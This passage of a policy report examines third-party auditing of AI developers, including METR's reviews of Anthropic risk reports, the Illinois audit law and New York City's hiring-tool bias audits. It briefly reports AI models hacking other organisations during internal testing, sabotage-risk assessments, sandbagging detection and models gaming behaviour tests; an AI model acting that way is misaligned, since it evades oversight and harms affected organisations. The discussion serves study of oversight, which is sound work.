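In October 2026 Anthropic chose the simpler method of letting auditors work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the six METR employees a workspace and company equipment, and had kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The arrangement lowers the risk of theft, but it makes METR more dependent on Anthropic, which can withdraw the access.

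Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already do something similar when a client withholds records. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how thoroughly an auditor investigated and what the auditor accepted without checking. Each level includes the access auditors have at the levels below it.

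| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of the system, with word probabilities and written reasoning; filters on or off; a few documents and key staff | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; all training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident records from all computing infrastructure; short-notice inspections of sites |
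| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break the safeguards; document review | Repeating some of the company's tests; longer attacks; looking for sandbagging; confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Continuous automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Several separate audit teams; physical checks of hardware; rewards for whistleblowers |
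| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties; compromised hardware or monitoring | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |
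| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Ready | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company may be mistaken or careless but isn't lying. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model. An AAL-2 auditor could examine every model on the company's list and find nothing wrong. An AAL-3 auditor would also compare the company's computing capacity with the work it has disclosed. If the disclosed projects account for only 70% of the computing power used in a month, the company has to explain the other 30%.

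Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for *frontier AI*, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to that frontier. They think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would trust the other's claims.

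The levels' names can mislead. AAL-1 shares the word "limited" with accountants' lower type of assurance, but Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't count work at this level as an audit. The levels measure how well the auditor checked, not how demanding the criteria were, so a developer could pass an AAL-3 audit against a weak safety policy.

### Why audit the whole company?

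An audit can be right about a model and still give readers the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, and their first example is an audit of a developer's best-behaved product. The auditor finds the flagship chatbot well controlled but does not test the company's research models, preview versions for business partners, versions retrained for particular customers, or internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked other organisations in 2026 did so during internal testing, which an audit of the public chatbots would not have covered.

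A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to write a fraudulent email campaign when asked directly. The same person could still assemble one by asking in separate conversations for a list of a company's staff, a polite notice about expiring passwords, and a program that sends personalised emails, each of which is harmless alone. The risk grows when a developer connects the model to tools and lets it carry out long tasks, because the model can then combine the pieces itself. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low. In both cases, an auditor who tests only the model will misjudge the risk of the system.

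Security has the same problem. A developer may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its models exposed, and a thief would target those computers. The remaining error on the list is *configuration drift*, in which changes around a model make the running system differ from the one assessed.

Auditors should therefore examine a company's models and systems together with its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Understanding how the company makes decisions helps auditors assess the models, systems and hardware. For example, an auditor who learns that a safety report's author would lose a bonus if the launch were delayed has good reason to check that report more carefully.

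With a fixed budget, an auditor who covers the whole company must examine each part less closely, and may check policies because they are easier to check than models. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may cover only one part of the company if its report makes clear what it leaves out. That seems sensible, but it relies on readers noticing the caveat. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on another developer's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model. That would apply to the supplier of the ranking system if it rents its model.

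### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's engagements at Anthropic have the most detailed public record. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out, and supplied further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR broadly agreed about the level of risk but criticised parts of the argument.

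Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, but the classification looks fair. METR judged a case that Anthropic wrote, mostly from evidence that Anthropic gathered, and the process wasn't designed to work if the developer tried to mislead its reviewer.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a February version of the report and a March revision. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, and pointed out where more analysis would have helped. METR (2026) also promised to publish an updated review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinions. Without that commitment, a company could get a favourable review of one text and publish another. This review also belongs at AAL-1.

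In its next review of an Anthropic report, METR (2026) examined the part of the February 2026 risk report on AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. METR had found in its own earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

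The February report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic hadn't published. METR had seen some of this material, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers learned that the report's argument was weak, but not whether Anthropic needed to withhold the material. Even so, this AAL-1 review is good evidence that an outsider will sometimes publish a negative opinion of a company it depends on for access. Finding the faults in the survey's reasoning took expertise more than deep access.

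METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally. An audit of their products would miss these risks. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The scope was wider than AAL-1 requires, but the one-month assessment window suggests that the depth was closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

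### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

In its deepest published assessment so far, METR examined whether AI was helping Anthropic build better AI faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

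METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines benchmark scores. On this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

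METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said this judgement was substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. The assessment provides good evidence that Anthropic's scores were rising faster, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

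The public can check even less of this than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason in a report about the dangers of faster AI development. But it also means readers must trust METR on important points. For example, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

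METR's agreement allowed it to say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures don't let anyone check the conclusion, but they prevent a redacted report from being mistaken for a complete one.

The assessment had several features of AAL-2, including almost three months of work, records of computing use, and interviews with staff. But it covered one question rather than the company's safety practices, and METR mostly analysed data that Anthropic had produced. The access seems close to AAL-2, and the overall level of assurance seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Members of the public see only the redacted version, so they have less reason to be confident than METR.

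On the same day, METR published a shorter review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with the private version, which METR had read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's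 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's own estimate, and the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate. But the sentence left out the company's admission that it might be wrong, in a report meant to inform the public about risk. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission, and querying the model would not have revealed it. The finding is small, but it is the clearest published example of what auditors can learn from access to private documents.

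### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Anthropic agreed to all of these reviews and could have refused. But from 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Similar laws in California and New York require large developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, but not to be audited.

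The audit duty applies to frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first penalty is about the price of one AAL-2 audit and at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue, so developers will probably worry more about customers and investors than about the fine.

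Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duties to make disclosures to the state and protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, and that the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later. The whistleblower rules could also help auditors, because an employee may know that a test was skipped even if the records don't show it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law also creates confidential channels for employees to report safety concerns.

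The *framework* is the developer's own document about how it manages serious risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's ability to help with cyberattacks before release, and to require a senior executive's approval if the model scores above 60%. The auditor can pick several releases, check that the tests came before the launches, and look for the approvals. The developer chooses the limit, as the ranking system's supplier chose its 15-point limit, so if the developer had set it at 80%, the auditor would check against 80%. A developer that fears a bad audit can also make its promises vaguer.

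Compliance with a company's own rules can still be a demanding test. The hard question in the August report was whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had written itself, and METR and Anthropic didn't fully agree. A yearly audit could expose such disagreements, provided that the framework's thresholds are clear enough to argue about.

An auditor's report has to show more than a pass or a fail to be useful. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents they publish if they describe what they removed and why. Illinois's law follows California's closely,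 so redactions are likely there too. METR also states whether the missing material affected the conclusions, a practice that would be worth copying.

The law may matter well beyond Illinois, because a developer is unlikely to run separate safety programmes for different states. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers estimate the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40% (Dougherty, 2026).

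### Is it too early to call this auditing?

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have taught the models to game those tests. Companies also don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Financial auditors can check accounts against established rules, but such rules mostly don't exist for the risk of losing control of AI.

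This objection is strong against any report that declares a model safe, but much weaker against audits of narrower claims. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether the model it tested is the one it sells, and whether the public report matches the private one. Auditors can answer these questions without a mature science of AI risk, and METR's work on the August report shows that the answers can be useful. Auditors would do best to start with such questions and describe their wider judgements about risk as expert opinion.

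Cotra would rather developers publish more of their evidence, so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. The November redactions show that this is far from happening. Giving the full report to a regulator would at least let one more group check it, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the same purpose.

Other critics object to the auditor rather than the method. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of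 interest.

METR's record is evidence that it doesn't simply want to please Anthropic. It took no payment for the November assessment, published an unfavourable review in May, and contradicted Anthropic's public wording about the August figure. But although METR can publish an opinion, it has no authority to stop a release or insist on seeing a file. Two and a half full-time staff also can't cover a company of Anthropic's size.

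The Illinois law deals with part of this, because from 2028 a large developer can't avoid an audit by withdrawing its invitation. But the developer will still choose and hire the auditor.

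## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on such software must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the software treats men, women and different ethnic groups, and must publish the results. Few employers have published anything, and the city has done little to find out why. The published audits often reveal very little about the employers that posted them.

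### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers *automated employment decision tools*. These are programs, based on machine learning or similar techniques, that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is a remote job attached to one. It covers screening applications as well as making the final decision, but not searching a bank of old CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied for a particular job.

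The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

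The law would cover the ranking system if the employer simply interviewed the 200 applicants with the highest scores. The same software would fall outside the law if the employer instead adopted a policy that gave the score a weight of 30%, work experience 40% and a recruiter's opinion 30%. As with California's rules, much depends on how the employer describes its own process, but New York City's law doesn't require the employer to describe it to anyone.

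A covered employer has three duties. The first is to make sure the tool has had a *bias audit* within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop or sell the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier. The city doesn't approve auditors. The supplier can commission an audit for its customers to share. The employer is still responsible for making sure the audit was done, according to the FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

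The employer must also publish a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the number of applicants in each group, each group's results, the number of applicants the auditor couldn't classify, the source of the data, and the date the employer began using the tool.

Finally, the employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. An applicant who objects to the tool may therefore have to withdraw.

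The law allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. New York City's penalty schedule sets the normal amounts at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. Even at $1,500 every day for a year, the fines for a missing audit would total $547,500.

Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain and disclose audit results, but it sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows that it interviews women at half the rate of men can publish that result and keep using the tool. Anti-discrimination law still applies, and applicants can still sue.

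### How to calculate the impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate *impact ratios*. For a tool that selects people, the calculation starts with each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who go forward:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most often selected group

Last year the employer in the running example interviewed 130 of 2,000 men (6.5%) and 70 of 2,000 women (3.5%). The men's ratio is 1.00 by definition, and the women's is 3.5 ÷ 6.5, or 0.54.

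US employers usually compare such ratios with the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has long used. Under this rule, an impact ratio below 0.8, meaning that a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, is evidence of adverse impact on that group. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the ratio alone can't establish whether a process discriminates unlawfully. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but employers know that lawyers will check their results against it.

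Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer decide who goes forward. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of all applicants, then calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scored above it. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

This second formula can make a tool look much fairer than it is in use. An auditor would normally apply it to the ranking system, because that system produces scores. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the interview figures above imply that about 56% of men and 44% of women scored above the median. The women's ratio is then 0.79, just below the four-fifths line. But the employer interviews only the top 5%, far above the median, and the ratio there is 0.54.

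Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by ethnicity and for combinations of the two. The combinations are one of the law's better features, because broader categories can hide a problem. In one of the department's own examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men. But only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33.

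The same example shows how unreliable ratios can be for small groups. It includes just 12 Asian women, so 25% means three people, and one more high score would have raised their ratio to 0.44. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that the rule routinely excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, who may be among those most at risk. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells bias audits. Reporting small groups with a clear warning, or combining several years of data, would probably be better.

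### How pooled data can hide a disparity

Auditors can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 500 men and 500 women.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | Women, 0.50 |
| Employer B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | Men, 0.83 |
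| A and B pooled | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | Women, 0.85 |

Employer A selects women at half the rate of men, but the pooled ratio is above the four-fifths threshold because Employer B slightly favours women. If A publishes the pooled audit on its website, a woman reading it there cannot tell that A's own ratio is 0.50.

Pooling can also create a disparity that neither employer has. Suppose Employer C selects half of its applicants of each sex, 400 of 800 men and 100 of 200 women, and Employer D selects a tenth of each, 20 of 200 men and 80 of 800 women. Pooled, they select 42% of men and 18% of women, a ratio of 0.43, because the women applied more often to the more selective employer. The employers in a pool don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, so differences like this are quite likely.

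An employer can rely on pooled data if it has never used the tool before or if it gave the auditor the data from its own use. In the second case, the rules don't require the auditor to report that employer's figures separately. The department's guidance confirms that even an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a full audit, may publish an audit based on pooled data, so Employer A's audit would be lawful.

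Pooling makes sense for a new customer with no data, or for a small employer with 30 applicants a year. For a large employer, a competent auditor could publish the employer's own ratios next to the pooled ones within minutes, since the auditor already has the data. Requiring this would be the most useful small change to the rules.

*Test data* is any data that didn't come from real use of the tool, such as made-up applications. An audit may use it if there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant" result, and the summary must explain why and say how the test data was obtained. The department set no standard for test data and didn't define statistical significance, so the auditor decides what counts as adequate for each. Cen and Alur use the law as an example of a wider problem, because its rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret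 the evidence.

### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, to look for audits as a job applicant would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers told them to record anything that might be relevant, then checked what they had found and wrote to employers to ask about anything missed.

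Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and employers of warehouse or shop staff may behave differently.

These figures are very low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the definition. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a visible audit is violating the law or exempt from it.

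Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later ran a longer and wider search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, where one audit covers one tool used for one kind of job. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, or roughly ten, had an audit they could find.

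By comparison, an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applications. This exaggerates the gap, since much of this software only stores applications or does no more than the law allows without an audit. Still, it is hard to believe that only ten or so of the country's largest companies let a score outweigh everything else at some stage of hiring in New York City.

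Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the tool is in use. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Employers often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have been lost if the researchers hadn't saved copies.

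### What the published audits contained

About 75% of the reports used real data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which the rest used. Some of the test data was close to useless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contained no information about the tool. With enough random scores, every group will have about the same scoring rate. Another audit used test data in which every group had an identical selection rate.

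When audits pooled data from several employers, readers usually couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer whose website they were reading. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the supplier HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses. The rules may well have allowed this, but someone choosing between two of these employers could have been looking at the same figure for both.

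Missing information about applicants was even more common. People often decline to state their sex or ethnicity, and the rules forbid employers from guessing. In 83% of the audits, one or both were unknown for some applicants, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Leaving out applicants whose sex is unknown can change the result substantially. Suppose a tool selected 100 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.90, however the tool treated those 100. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 90 of 600, or 15%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool selected every one, the ratio would be 1.58.

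Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is extreme, because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still high enough that a published ratio of 0.85 isn't reassuring unless the reader also knows how many people it leaves out.

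The published ratios were mostly favourable. The 18 reports in the Cornell study included some duplicates, and the 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results differ partly because the second counts audits rather than ratios, and one audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios in the larger collection involved ethnicity, or ethnicity and sex together, rather than sex alone.

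Some employers may have published only favourable audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then decided not to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer might have stopped using the tool. Nobody knows how common this is, but employers have a strong incentive to withhold poor results, because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines.

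### What the auditors said

For the companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees had seen what happens before a report is published, including in cases where it never is. But not every auditor with published work agreed to take part, and people who sell audits have an interest in a law that makes more companies buy them.

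According to Groves and colleagues, industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. The change from the law to the rules fits that account. The 2021 law did not define "substantially assist", and an ordinary reader might think a score that removes 3,800 of 4,000 applicants substantially assists the decision, however the employer weights it. Under the final 2023 rules, a score meets the definition only if it outweighs every other criterion.

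Auditors also struggled to get data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the supplier often holds the scores and doesn't have to share them. The city put the duty on employers because many suppliers are based elsewhere, outside its jurisdiction. An employer that wants to comply should get a right to the data written into its contract with the supplier before it buys the tool.

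Nine of the interviewees called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address anyway because clients cared about it, so the rule influenced auditors' work even though the law never mentions it. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. One firm might only calculate ratios, while another advised clients more broadly on reducing bias.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that auditors must rely on data from the company they are auditing. They suspected from the mix of ethnic groups in some reports that the data came from outside New York. The rules don't forbid that, though the department's guidance says the audit should explain any limit on region or period. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited tools at random and re-run them in full, alongside the auditor and the developer. The cost would be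 modest, and an employer that might face such a check would be less tempted to supply selective data.

### The State Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which would gain from stricter enforcement because it sells bias audits; it produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

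The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Although these violations are unproven, the gap is strong evidence that the department's review was superficial. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

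The choice of companies matters even more than the 17-to-one discrepancy. All 32 came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

For those employers, the department depended on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

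A working helpline wouldn't have solved the problem. The department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation. Applicants learn that a tool exists mainly from the employer's notice, so if an employer sends no notice and posts no audit, they have very little information on which to base a complaint. Complaints were extremely rare, and the Comptroller found that the department hadn't looked into why. This law would probably produce few complaints whether or not employers complied.

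### What the city has changed since

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It still agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised staff training, better records and clearer instructions for complaints. It also said it would consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools when it investigates.

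The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. The promised improvements should help it handle the cases that reach it, but the first two refusals are more serious because they leave it with no reliable way to find an employer that stays silent.

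The department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. Sam Levine, who became commissioner about ten months before the alert, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale expects the department to scrutinise algorithmic decisions along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The advice is good for any employer, but the prediction is about the department's general approach rather than this law in particular.

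New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could fill some of the gap that the department declined to fill, if the people doing it can find out which employers use such tools. Applicants and researchers still have no easy way to find this out. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the bias audit law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to the rules and a complaint form but not to any collection of published audits.

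### Was it the definition, the enforcement or the metric?

The narrow definition is probably the main reason why so few employers published audits. It explains why 23 of 26 employers said that they were exempt, it matches what the auditors reported, and it gives employers an easy, lawful way to avoid publishing one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 26 employers chose to reply and an employer that is breaking the law has a strong motive to say that the law doesn't apply.

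Weak enforcement explains why some employers paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't post it, which the definition can't explain. It also makes the definition easier to abuse. An employer's written policy can give the score a weight of 30% while its recruiters open only the 200 highest-scoring applications. An inspector could discover this in a single visit, but without inspections the written policy is enough to keep the tool outside the definition.

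The data can't separate these two causes precisely, because employers publish no audit in either case. The department could test this fairly easily by choosing 50 large employers at random from those with no published audit, asking each how its recruiters use scores, and checking the answers against the software's records. If most turned out to be exempt, the definition would be the main cause, and otherwise enforcement would be. The city refuses to look for violations without a complaint, so it isn't planning to run such a test.

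The thin metric explains why the existing audits provide so little information, and the evidence for this is the strongest of the three because it comes from the published documents themselves. The metric doesn't explain why there are so few audits, since an employer could satisfy it easily. Better enforcement alone would therefore produce many more reports with pooled data, missing applicants and ratios calculated at the median. Even with perfect data, an impact ratio compares only how often groups succeed, and can't show whether the tool picks people who would do the job well.

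### Was it worth having?

*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of independent audits that made hiring fairer. It also records some successes. The law gave auditors a standard calculation, and auditors said that some clients had adopted wider safeguards that they might not have adopted otherwise. One interviewee saw the law as a first attempt, which was bound to be bad but had to come before better ones.

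The law also had benefits. It created a small market, with at least 11 auditors behind the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work in that market, criticise the law but welcome it as a step towards standard audits, although they sell the service it requires. More importantly, the law lets outsiders spot poor audits. Researchers could discover the random test data and the repeated figures only because employers had to post their audits. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 audits would be very difficult, because those reports normally stay between the certifier and its client. Outsiders can't recheck METR's redacted work on Anthropic either.

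That benefit goes mainly to researchers and future legislators. An applicant in New York is still unlikely to find an audit. The students who searched in applicants' place clicked through an average of 19 pages when they found nothing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to a public register in a standard format and keep old audits available. This would cost little, and nobody would have to hunt for the audits.

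A register would still omit employers that consider themselves exempt. A legislator copying this law could require every large employer that uses scoring software to file a short signed statement of how it uses the scores, even if it claims to need no audit. The employer in the running example would have to sign a statement that its recruiters give the score less weight than experience, and an inspector could check that statement against the 3,800 applications that nobody opened.

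## Can a benchmark score prove compliance?

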